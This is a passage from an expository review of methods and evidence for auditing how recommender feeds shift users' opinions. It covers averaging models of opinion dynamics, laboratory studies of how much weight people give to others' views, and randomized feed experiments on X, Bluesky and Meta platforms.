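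The number of discussions may be the largest obstacle. The simulations used twice as many discussions as probes, or 360 discussions for Reed College. If each took ten weeks to settle and they ran one after another, the study would last 69 years. Discussions on different issues could run at the same time, but then each person would have to trust a given source as much on vaccines as on taxes or football. The method also assumes that distant content keeps its full weight, so it would need changes if users reject such content.

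Anchored people's first opinions act like private fixed sources, so an auditor who recorded them before each discussion began could also use them as probes. If everyone were anchored and there were at least as many suitably varied issues as users, the data would in principle determine all the relative weights, including each person's relative anchoring. The weights would still have to stay the same across issues.

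### When polls miss individual changes

Many audits could not measure whole networks and would use surveys instead. The kind of survey matters, because individuals can change their opinions while the population appears unchanged. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows this in a model where anchored users respond to a feed but not to one another.

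In the simplest version, the feed picks a random item for each user and shows it forever. A user who starts at x(0) and sees content at r ends up at

(1 − g) x(0) + g r, where g = c/(a + c).

The recommender's share of the final opinion is again g, so the individual shift is g(r − x(0)). Suppose initial opinions and recommendations are independent and have the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The mean squared individual shift is then 2g²σ², and the final opinions have a standard deviation of σ√((1 − g)² + g²).

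As anchoring vanishes, g approaches 1 and the mean squared individual shift approaches 2σ². Yet the standard deviation returns to σ and the population's final distribution matches its initial one, because each person has adopted the position of a randomly chosen item, and the items' positions have the same distribution as the initial opinions.

| Recommender's share, g | Standard deviation of final opinions | Root mean squared individual shift | Correlation between first and final opinions |
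|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.82σ | 0.28σ | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 0.71σ | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.82σ | 1.13σ | 0.24 |
| 1 | σ | 1.41σ | 0 |

A repeated cross-sectional poll uses a new sample of people each time, so it can estimate only the second column. It could not distinguish a recommender with a share of 0.2 from one with a share of 0.8, although individual shifts are four times as large at 0.8. A panel would reveal the difference because it follows the same people over time.

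A panel measures how much people's answers change, but not how much of that change the recommender caused. People answer the same question slightly differently on different days. If that random variation has a standard deviation of τ, the mean squared change between two surveys is 2τ² even when nobody's opinion has moved. To isolate the recommender's influence, an auditor would still need a comparison panel with the baseline feed.

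The exact result requires a recommender that never learns from its users. A feed that looks for items close to each user's opinion would normally cause smaller shifts. Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated recommenders that regularly try new items and keep those that users like best. With little or no anchoring, the overall distribution tended to change least in the settings where individual opinions shifted most. This pattern weakened as anchoring increased.

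### Influence or selection

Even a complete panel may not show why someone's opinion moved. In the earlier example, either Ben or the feed could have moved Ana from 0.4 to 0.5. But a new job may instead be gradually changing her mind, and the interests that led her to it may also have led her to befriend Ben and click on posts like his. In that case, her trust weights on Ben and the feed could both be zero.

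Shalizi and Thomas explain why the data cannot rule this out. Ben's past opinion is a clue to his unrecorded traits. Because similar people become friends, his traits are a clue to Ana's, and Ana's traits help determine her next opinion. Ben's opinion therefore predicts hers even if he has no influence on her. Controlling for Ana's earlier opinion does not remove the connection. Assuming that all the relationships are linear does not remove it either, so an auditor cannot solve the problem just by assuming the DeGroot model.

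One proposed test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ana names Ben as a friend but he does not name her, influence should run mainly from Ben to Ana, so his past behaviour should predict hers better than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas found such an asymmetry in a simulated network without any influence. It can arise when people who are named as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

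The confounding disappears if researchers record either all the traits that shape opinions or all the traits that shape friendships. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, existing network data are very unlikely to contain enough of them. A recommender's influence may be easier to estimate than a friend's, because the recommender chooses posts based on stored inputs. A platform could in principle compare users with identical inputs who happened to see different posts. This requires a ranking that is partly random, as with the exploration rate in Rossi and colleagues' model, because otherwise identical inputs produce identical feeds. Outside auditors rarely have those inputs, which is one reason to assign feeds at random instead.

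### Fitting models to platform traces

Researchers have fitted opinion models to the records people leave on platforms. Before trusting such a fit, it makes sense to test the method on simulated data with known parameters.

*Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) estimates the parameters of a slightly randomized Deffuant–Weisbuch model from everyone's starting opinion and a record of who met whom and whether each meeting changed their opinions. When the speed μ was known, the estimator recovered the confidence bound ε almost exactly, even with ten people. When ε was known, it overestimated μ by about 10–15%, and more data did not remove the bias. Only meetings that change opinions carry information about μ, and they are more common when μ is high. When both parameters were unknown, very different combinations sometimes fitted the data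 almost equally well. Speed was again hard to recover, even with far better records than a platform would supply.

In practice the opinions themselves are usually hidden too. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi, 2020) estimated them from users' interactions and choice of forum, using Jager and Amblard's model of attraction and repulsion. On simulated data, with opinions from −1 to 1, the average error in initial opinions was 0.13 to 0.16 in three scenarios and 0.34 in the fourth, which led to consensus. If the true opinions were spread evenly over the scale, guessing 0 for everyone would give an average error of 0.5.

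Monti and colleagues then fitted the model to ten years of posts by 375 politically active Reddit users. The consensus scenario fitted best, which suggested that repulsion was uncommon, but this was also the scenario in which the method had recovered opinions least accurately. As an external check, they compared the estimated distance between each user and forum with the scores that the user's posts received there. Posts scored lower at greater distances, but the correlation was only −0.127, so distance accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores.

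Accuracy can be much higher when the aim is to identify whom people support. Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, studied Twitter before the 2017 French presidential election. In the voter model, each user repeatedly copies the party of a randomly chosen account, and trust weights set the probability of choosing each account. Vendeville treated the accounts of political organizations as fixed sources and used each user's retweets as the weights. The equation for the long-run probability that a user supports each party has the same form as Wai and colleagues' steady state. The most probable party matched independent labels for 92.5% of users.

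The model's accuracy is good evidence that retweets reveal political support, but weak evidence of influence. Among users who had retweeted a political organization directly, the model was right for 96.2%, while choosing the party they had retweeted most was right for 95.1%. People tend to retweet parties they already support, so the model would fit well even if nobody had persuaded anyone. Networks based on whom users followed or mentioned gave worse results.

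Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026), in *D-MODD*, inferred Twitter users' opinions on climate change from their retweets in 2022. They found that opinions drifted towards two positions, one accepting climate science and one denying it, with an unstable point between them. The inferred opinions agreed with a language model's reading of users' own tweets in 96% of 576 cases. However, this check included only users whose tweets and inferred opinions each placed them clearly on one side, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the inferences are for people near the middle, who are the most likely to switch.

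*Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche, 2026) used the same data to estimate how often users changed sides and how this depended on the accounts around them. About 2.5% switched each week early in the year and about 1.3% in the summer. Such low rates are very sensitive to errors in the inferred opinions. If the method put a random 1% of users on the wrong side each week, independently of the week before, about 2% would appear to switch even if nobody had changed their mind. Real errors probably persist from week to week, which would create fewer false switches. The method also used overlapping three-week periods, which make opinions look more stable than they are.

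The mix of participants in the debate changed as well. Of the 114,000 accounts in the summer data, 77,400 had not been in the winter data, and the newcomers who denied climate change rarely switched. The study also inferred both users' opinions and their social surroundings from retweets, so users will tend to resemble their surroundings whether or not those surroundings influence them. Achitouv and colleagues found that well-connected users switched less often, but they do not claim to know whether the connections caused this persistence or resulted from it.

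None of these fits includes a recommender. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) comes closer with a model of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One stage estimates which politicians' and news outlets' posts the platform shows each user, and another estimates which of those posts the user retweets. In 54 of 55 months, the model predicted retweets better than a baseline that repeated the previous month's. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown.

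The simulated debates also followed changes in the real one from month to month. The correlation was 0.86 for the number of retweets per user, 0.85 for the variety of accounts that users retweeted and 0.61 for the separation between audiences. But the model underestimated retweets and variety and overestimated separation, probably because its users can only retweet accounts that they retweeted the month before.

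Pisani and colleagues did not observe which posts users saw. A user who retweets five posts may have seen 50 and shared a tenth of them, or seen 500 and shared a hundredth. The model separates exposure from response through assumptions about how each works, and its predictions for a different feed depend on those assumptions. With platform logs of the posts each user saw, an auditor could check the exposure stage directly. The response stage would still describe retweets, which people can start or stop without changing their beliefs.

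## Whether people average, and with what weights

Researchers can rarely tell from platform records whether Ana changed her mind because of Ben or because the two were already alike. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides at random who sees whose opinion. Researchers can therefore test directly whether people average the opinions they see, how much weight they give to others' opinions, and whether that weight stays the same.

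### Averaging or reasoning

The main alternative to averaging is Bayesian updating. A Bayesian uses probability theory to work out what each neighbour's guess reveals, and so avoids counting the same information twice. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) compared the two rules using 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico. In each game, seven people guessed which of two bags the experimenters had chosen. Everyone first got a private clue that was right five times out of seven. They then saw their network neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average.

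Because there were only two possible guesses, people could not average them, so DeGroot's rule becomes majority rule, in which people adopt the most common guess among their neighbours and themselves. Majority rule can leave a group divided even without anchoring or confidence bounds. Suppose three people each see the other two and one outsider, and all three guess yellow. Each counts three yellow guesses against at most one blue, so none of them ever changes. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call such a group a clan. Bayesian members would realize that their friends' repeated guesses add no new information, and that an outsider who changes their guess may have learned something.

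The table shows how often people departed from what they would have done if everyone were Bayesian and everyone knew this.

| Behaviour | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong guess | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone responds to a neighbour who sees nothing they don't | 93.1% | 61.4% |
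| Someone changes their guess although they could already know what most of the clues said | 94.5% | 60.0% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The difference between those shares could be due to chance, but the two groups almost certainly differed in how often their clans got stuck. Weights estimated in one population may therefore be wrong for another. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrects a theorem about when Bayesians should copy a neighbour, but the correction does not affect the experimental results.

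Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, also found that averaging matched more individual decisions than Bayesian updating. But each model correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the opinions groups agreed on. A rule can describe most single steps well and still predict long-run opinions poorly, because errors in early rounds change what everyone sees later. Participants also behaved differently when they knew more about the network, which DeGroot's rule does not allow. They gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though they adjusted for the overlap less carefully than a Bayesian would.

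This discounting seems to be far from complete. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) compared 130 sparse networks with 130 dense ones and found that people learned less well in the dense ones, where neighbours' guesses overlap more. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues in which people in networks of four could pass on exact numbers. The final averages showed double counting, as DeGroot's rule predicts.

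Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, used larger networks of 18 people and more than 800 participants. Neither rule fitted the results. Both predict that people whose first guess is in the local minority will switch in the second round, but at least 40% did not. Chandrasekhar and colleagues had found that about 87% of second-round guesses followed the local majority, but many of those people were already in the majority and had nothing to change, so the figure is weaker evidence of switching than it seems.

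### How far people move towards others

Researchers can measure how much weight people give to others from numerical estimates, but not from yes-or-no guesses. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of dots that were blue. In 13 of the groups, each of the 40 members had four neighbours. Members gave an estimate, then twice saw their neighbours' average and revised their own estimate.

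The spread of estimates within these groups fell from 0.96 to 0.55, measured in standard deviations of the first answers to each question. If everyone used the same weights in both revisions and the first estimates were independent, a fall of that size would correspond to a weight of a little over 0.7 on one's own estimate. This figure is rough, and it cannot be used to work out how people divided the remaining weight among their neighbours, because they saw only their neighbours' average.

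The experiment also gives evidence that weights differ between people. When ties are mutual and everyone has four neighbours, the group's average cannot change if all members give their own estimate the same weight and divide the rest equally among their neighbours. Yet the error of the average fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with a drop in 12 of the 13 groups. Unless people improved just by looking at the picture again, those with worse estimates must have tended to move further. An auditor who assigned everyone the same weight would wrongly predict no change in the average.

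Results about accuracy do not transfer easily to other groups. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people. They found that whether influence makes a crowd more accurate depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the network's structure.

A single number may also not be enough to describe an opinion. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed 59 people other people's answers and how confident those people were. Their map of how strongly people influence one another depends on confidence as well as opinion. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that most of the learning in its experiments came from people who admitted they were undecided. On a scale from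 0 to 1, someone who has no idea and someone who firmly believes in a compromise may both appear at 0.5, although the first is probably much easier to persuade.

### Distance and dislike

All these experiments used questions with right answers. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) used issues without right answers, which makes its results more relevant to beliefs about politics or values. In the first study, 89 students in the Netherlands rated their opinions from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion on an issue, and rated their own again.

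On average, people moved further when the other opinion was further away. The fitted curve gives shifts of about 8 points at a distance of 40, 13 at 60 and 17 at 80. Each shift is about a fifth of the distance, consistent with a constant trust weight of 0.2. At a distance of 20, the shift was only about 2 points. Near zero, people on average moved slightly away, perhaps because someone who already agrees can only move away.

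These figures may overstate the influence. Answers vary from one occasion to the next, so someone whose first answer happened to be unusually far from the other person's would tend to give a closer one the second time anyway. A comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone's opinion would show how much of the shift this explains.

In the second study, 100 students exchanged opinions in pairs. Takács and colleagues used it to look for a confidence bound, a distance beyond which people ignore another person's opinion. If people had such bounds, even different ones, the share who kept their opinion should rise with distance. Instead, about 75% kept their opinion in the quarter of cases with the smallest distances, compared with about 51% in the rest. The share was almost the same at middle and large distances.

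*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) describes older persuasion experiments with a different result, in which opinion change grew with distance only up to a point and then declined. The type of message may explain the difference, since a persuasive message, unlike a stranger's rating, gives people arguments to reject. A gradual decline also fits a confidence bound less well than it fits the earlier model, in which users increasingly reject more distant recommendations.

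Takács and colleagues also tested whether people move away from those they dislike. In about half the exchanges, participants learned unflattering things about their partner, such as that the partner had sent them an insulting message or refused to cooperate in a game. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in the other exchanges, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the average liking score fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100, still on the positive side of neutral. The study is good evidence that large disagreements do not generally repel people, but it provides little evidence of how they respond to political opponents they detest.

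Some earlier experiments seemed to find repulsion, but Takács and colleagues point out that participants saw the opinions of an opposing group together with more extreme opinions from their own group. They may have moved towards their own side without being repelled by the other. A feed that shows users their opponents' posts alongside those of more extreme allies can make the two effects equally hard to distinguish.

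### Anchoring or fading weights

Opinions shifted less after a second round of influence than after the first. Takács and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that weights are constant, but anchoring could produce the same pattern with constant weights. Suppose someone gives a weight of a to their initial opinion (their anchoring), c to a source whose opinion is initially a distance d away, and the rest to their current opinion. The first shift is cd and the second is c(1 − a − c)d. If c = 0.2, the second shift is 80% as large as the first without anchoring, and 50% as large with an anchoring of 0.3.

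Weights that shrink over time can look almost the same as anchoring. The table shows the share of the original gap that each of two people has closed. One is not anchored but gives the source a weight that starts at 0.2 and halves each round. The other gives the source a constant weight of 0.2 and has an anchoring of 0.37.

| | Fading weight | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.20 | 0.20 |
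| After two rounds | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| After three rounds | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Eventually | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Three rounds after the source then disappears | 0.35 | 0.09 |

No realistic survey could distinguish an anchored person from an unanchored one while the source was present. The difference appears only after the source is gone, when the anchored person's opinion drifts back and the other's does not. If an experiment ends while people are still hearing from one another, the anchoring model could therefore fit the data well even if nobody was anchored.

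Davidson and Ye write that extensive empirical research supports the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people stay partly anchored to their initial opinions. They cite Friedkin's work with Johnsen in 2011 and with Bullo in 2017. This support makes anchoring a sensible starting assumption, but only measurements taken after a discussion has ended could rule out fading weights.

Agranov and colleagues' experiment shows that first impressions influence people's later guesses. In one of their networks, a central person saw everyone else's guesses. When that person's first guess was in the minority, they switched to the correct answer in the second round 59% of the time. In new sessions where the central person received no private clue, the figure rose to 90%. They had still made a first guess, so in the original sessions the private clue probably discouraged switching more than the guess itself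 did.

### Weights that depend on the source and the question

If people used fixed weights and treated all neighbours equally, each would have a fixed threshold and would switch whenever enough neighbours disagreed with them. Agranov and colleagues checked this for 398 participants by comparing the largest opposing majority each had resisted with the smallest that had made them switch. Only 65 behaved consistently with a fixed threshold. A single careless guess is enough to fail this test, so it probably exaggerates how unstable the weights were.

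There is stronger evidence that trust responds to what people see. Participants were more likely to copy the central person if that person had just changed their guess, which suggested that the central person was paying attention to others. Participants also copied more when they knew that the central person had no private clue. Among those on the edge of the network, disagreement with the central person had lowered copying by about 53 percentage points, and knowing this reduced that gap by more than a quarter. Even a model whose weights change from round to round on a fixed schedule cannot reproduce this, because the weights participants used depended on what the central person did.

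Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2015), in *Belief diffusion in social networks*, found that answers to logical questions spread very differently from answers to factual ones. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, the question mattered more than the characteristics of the participants. An auditor who estimated someone's weights on one issue could therefore be badly wrong about their weights on another. This is a particular problem for methods that combine discussions of many issues to recover a single trust matrix.

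People may also use different rules altogether. *A Comment on “Learning from Aggregated Opinion”* discusses three online experiments in which Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths showed people summaries of what others believed. A Bayesian model predicted the changes in belief best overall, but simpler rules described many individuals better. Poll results and like counts are also summaries of this kind, so averaging might describe how people respond to them less well than it describes how they respond to a friend.

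### The dispute over calibration

Critics complain that modellers often choose parameters for convenience and then study the results in simulations. Moussaïd and colleagues wrote in 2013 that existing physics-based models of opinion formation lacked systematic empirical validation. The complaint is most serious for models whose outcomes can change abruptly with a small change in a parameter, such as the Hegselmann–Krause model near its threshold for consensus. An auditor cannot use that model to predict whether people will reach consensus without an estimate of their actual confidence bound. There is no sign in Takács and colleagues' data that such a bound exists.

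Modellers have several replies. Davidson and Ye cite evidence for anchoring. Takács and colleagues' results support the simplest assumption, a shift proportional to distance, over more elaborate ones. Some theorems, such as the limit on how far averaging can move anyone, hold whatever the weights are. A model can also help work out what a mechanism would imply even if nobody has measured its parameters.

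Letting weights depend on everything people have observed would be more realistic, but Agranov and colleagues warn that it might give the model so much freedom that it would explain very little. An averaging model with a few constant weights can at least be shown to be wrong. The replies justify using the models to decide what to look for, but not taking numerical forecasts from uncalibrated simulations.

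### What an auditor can assume

It is reasonable to assume that people, on average, move part of the way towards the opinions they see and give most of the weight to their own. The evidence does not support assuming by default that people ignore opinions far from their own (a confidence bound) or move away from them (repulsion). A weight of about 0.2 on another person's opinion is a plausible starting value for planning a similar experiment.

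Using that value as the recommender weight would be a mistake. Participants in these experiments gave their full attention to one opinion, or to a few, and then immediately answered again. If each post in a feed had a weight of 0.2, 20 posts at the same position would close about 99% of the gap between a user and that position, and anyone who scrolled for ten minutes would come to agree with their feed. The weight per post must usually be far smaller, but these experiments cannot show how small.

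An auditor therefore has to measure the recommender weight on the platform, for the issue in question, and how it varies between users, because the same average weight can produce different shifts in opinion over time. Suppose a feed always shows the same position, and users listen only to it and to themselves. If everyone gives the feed a weight of 0.2, the average user closes 20% of the gap between their opinion and the feed's position after one round and 89% after ten. If half the users give it 0.4 and the others ignore it, the average is still 20% after one round but only 50% after ten. Takács and colleagues' participants looked more like the second case, since roughly half of them did not move at all. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to follow the same individuals through several rounds, and should also record how confident they are and whether they had an opinion to begin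 with.

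## What experiments on real feeds show about fixed weights

To measure a feed's influence outside the laboratory, researchers have to change the feeds of people who already use a platform. In an averaging model whose weights are all fixed, switching a ranked feed on should move users towards its content, and switching it off should move comparable users back by a similar amount. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested both changes at once on X, formerly Twitter.

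### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States, recruited by the survey company YouGov, to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed reordered posts from the accounts a user followed, hid some and added posts from other accounts. X let users choose between the two feeds at the time, and before the experiment 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic one and 24% the chronological one.

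This created two experiments, one among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed and one among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. In each, some people switched to the other feed and the rest stayed on the one they had.

The main result concerns an index of political attitudes, which combines answers about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm on moved the index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. With fixed weights, switching it off should have moved the index by a similar amount in a liberal direction. Instead the index moved by 0.02 in a conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. The individual answers follow the same pattern:

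| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Switched off | Stayed algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects on the index, the two estimates should add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, and their P-values imply that this sum has a standard error of about 0.05. A discrepancy this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. The P-value for switching off also implies a confidence interval for its effect of about −0.03 to 0.06. If the effect of switching on was 0.12, switching off could therefore have reversed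 at most about a quarter of it.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that the effects on opinions were small by conventional standards but had emerged after only seven weeks. Participants answered the attitude questions only at the end, so their answers can be used to compare groups but not to measure how far any individual moved.

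### New follows as changed weights

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effect lasted because people kept following the conservative activists it had introduced them to. They base this on data from 2,387 participants who shared their account names.

These new follows also changed the chronological feed. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched, an increase of 9 percentage points (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment. By comparison, a person's algorithmic feed had only about 3 percentage points more conservative posts than the same person's chronological feed. New follows may have changed what people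 saw more than the ranking did.

The weight Ana gives an account depends on how many of its posts she sees and how far each one moves her. Following a new account changes how many of its posts she sees, and therefore its weight, even if her response to each post stays the same. Suppose her friends' average opinion is 0.4 and she gives no weight to her own. A recommender with a weight of 0.05 shows her content at 0.8. While using the recommender, she follows an activist at 0.9 and gives that account a weight of 0.12, taken from her friends.

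| | Ana's opinion |
|---|---|
| Before the algorithm | 0.40 |
| Algorithm on, activist followed | 0.48 |
| Algorithm off, activist still followed | 0.46 |

Switching the algorithm on raises her opinion by 0.08, while switching it off lowers her opinion by only 0.02. This is about the largest reversal consistent with the X data, so at least about three quarters of the algorithm's influence would have to come through new follows. If only half did, switching the algorithm off should have had a clearly visible effect.

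Switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative posts in people's feeds by 0.35 standard deviations, while switching it off did not change that share significantly. Attitudes changed only when the feed's political lean changed, as they would if people's response to each post were constant. However, only 599 people supplied the feed data at the end of the study.

The evidence has two gaps. Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feeds but not the follows, so they showed that the algorithm changed follows and attitudes, but not that the new follows caused the change in attitudes. They also never switched the algorithm off again for the people who had just switched it on. The people who switched it off were a different group, some of whom may have used it for years. Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected such a one-sided result, and described the new follows as their "proposed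 mechanism".

There is some evidence that people rarely change whom they follow. In *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment with followers of misinformation, nudges did not change whom they followed. If people have used an algorithm for years before an audit begins, their chronological feeds may therefore already reflect the algorithm's influence.

The effects of the recommender and the network are also hard to separate when nobody changes whom they follow. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 users in a fixed network. Ranking all posts by popularity concentrated attention on a few posts, largely regardless of how well connected their creators were. When the same ranking gave priority to followed accounts, it favoured well-connected creators. Morini and colleagues conclude that unequal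 visibility on real platforms is not the effect of the recommender alone. They did not model opinions, but their result suggests that a recommender weight estimated on one network may not apply to another.

### Explanations that keep the weights fixed

People had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may have already differed in how they would respond. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a college education. They also used X more often, and more of them used it for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used people's characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen, and the effects did not vary significantly with that prediction.

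These checks cannot rule out differences that nobody measured. Gauthier and colleagues concede that a trait such as autonomy or a desire for control might influence both which feed people chose and how they responded to it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises a similar concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). If different weights alone explained the result, people who had avoided the algorithm would have to be about four times as responsive to it as those who used it. That would be surprising but possible, perhaps because the content was new to them.

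The groups' friends may also have differed in their opinions, which the experiment did not measure. As the earlier example of switching a feed on and off showed, a feed has little effect on people whose friends already share its position. The accounts that long-term users followed may have leaned towards the algorithm's content because the algorithm had recommended them, or because these users had always preferred such accounts. The experiment shows that the algorithm can cause this kind of difference, but not how much of the existing difference it caused.

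Another possibility is that long-term users had already moved as far as the feed could move them. If their friends were also close to the feed's position, and nobody was anchored, switching the feed off would leave opinions unchanged. The answers in the table give this some support, since people who had just switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along.

Fixed weights, however, make it difficult to explain how quickly people who switched on the algorithm caught up with long-term users. The participants were scattered across the platform and most of their friends' feeds had not changed, so their friends should have held them back. People who switched on closed about 85% of the gap on policy priorities and almost all of it on Zelensky. If long-term users were already at the feed's position, the feed would need nearly all the weight that people did not give themselves.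 New follows explain the speed more easily, because they change much of what people hear from everyone else. The comparison is rough, since long-term users might have differed from the others even without the algorithm.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that switching the algorithm on changed attitudes and follows, and that switching it off did not have the opposite effect among existing users. It is weaker evidence that new follows explain these results. An averaging model could include new follows by letting the trust matrix change slowly in response to the feed, but this would require data on how people choose whom to follow.

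### Re-ranking hostile posts

An experiment that changes the feed in both directions for similar people avoids the problem of self-selected groups. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports such an experiment with 1,256 US partisans on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feed as it loaded, without X's cooperation.

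A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile. Participants saw an unchanged feed for three days. Then, for a week, one group saw fewer hostile posts and another saw more, each with its own comparison group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

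The changes in exposure were very unequal, so the nearly equal shifts in feelings do not establish the symmetry that fixed weights predict. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, and the other saw 23% more. The reduction warmed feelings by 2.1 degrees, so if the response were proportional to exposure, the increase should cool them by about 0.5. The confidence interval for the cooling runs from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees, which is compatible with both a proportional response and a much stronger reaction to added hostility. The added posts may also have differed from the posts that the other group stopped seeing, because they came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's political side.

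These results are compatible with the X experiment's finding that affective polarization stayed the same. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure to posts selected as likely to polarize, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings in the final survey the day after the experiment and did not check later whether the change lasted. Their study is therefore better evidence of how people respond while a feed is different than of whether their weights stay fixed afterwards.

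### Longer experiments with new algorithms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election. They assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankings or to the platforms' usual feeds. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Others added news from a range of sources or replaced political posts with ones that might appeal to both parties or challenge partisan stereotypes.

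Together, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The effect was significant at the 5% level, which is fairly modest evidence in a study with ten main outcomes, although all five rankings had effects in the same direction. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or news knowledge.

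One ranking showed people posts that challenge stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a stereotypically conservative position. Stray and colleagues justify it partly by citing an opinion-dynamics model, Dandekar and colleagues' model of biased assimilation. The ranking did not significantly reduce polarization on its own, and users reported worse experiences with it. The experiment was not designed to test the model, so the result does not refute it, but it does show that a ranking with a plausible theoretical basis may not measurably reduce polarization.

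Stray and colleagues found no larger change in feelings after months of treatment than Piccardi and colleagues had found after a week. The averaging models can explain this, because the effect on one user soon levels off when that user's friends keep their usual feeds. The comparison is rough because the rankings differed and Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw on their phones. They also could not estimate the effect of changing everyone's feed, but they expect it to be larger, because less polarized users would share posts that are less polarizing and creators would adapt to the new ranking. The averaging models also predict that this effect can be larger, even if creators do not adapt.

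*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in Nature in 2026, describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the same election. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 US partisans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that made extreme political users less prominent. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed amplified contentious content, and that the redesigned feed reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable. Brady and colleagues argue that amplification distorts users' ideas of how other people talk about politics. This would be a problem for averaging models that assume people hear their friends' opinions accurately, because a feed could change what Ana believes Ben thinks without changing Ben's opinion.

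### The Meta studies and the dispute over them

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence came from studies that academics conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. In separate experiments on Facebook or Instagram, they replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones, limited reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did substantially change the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less.

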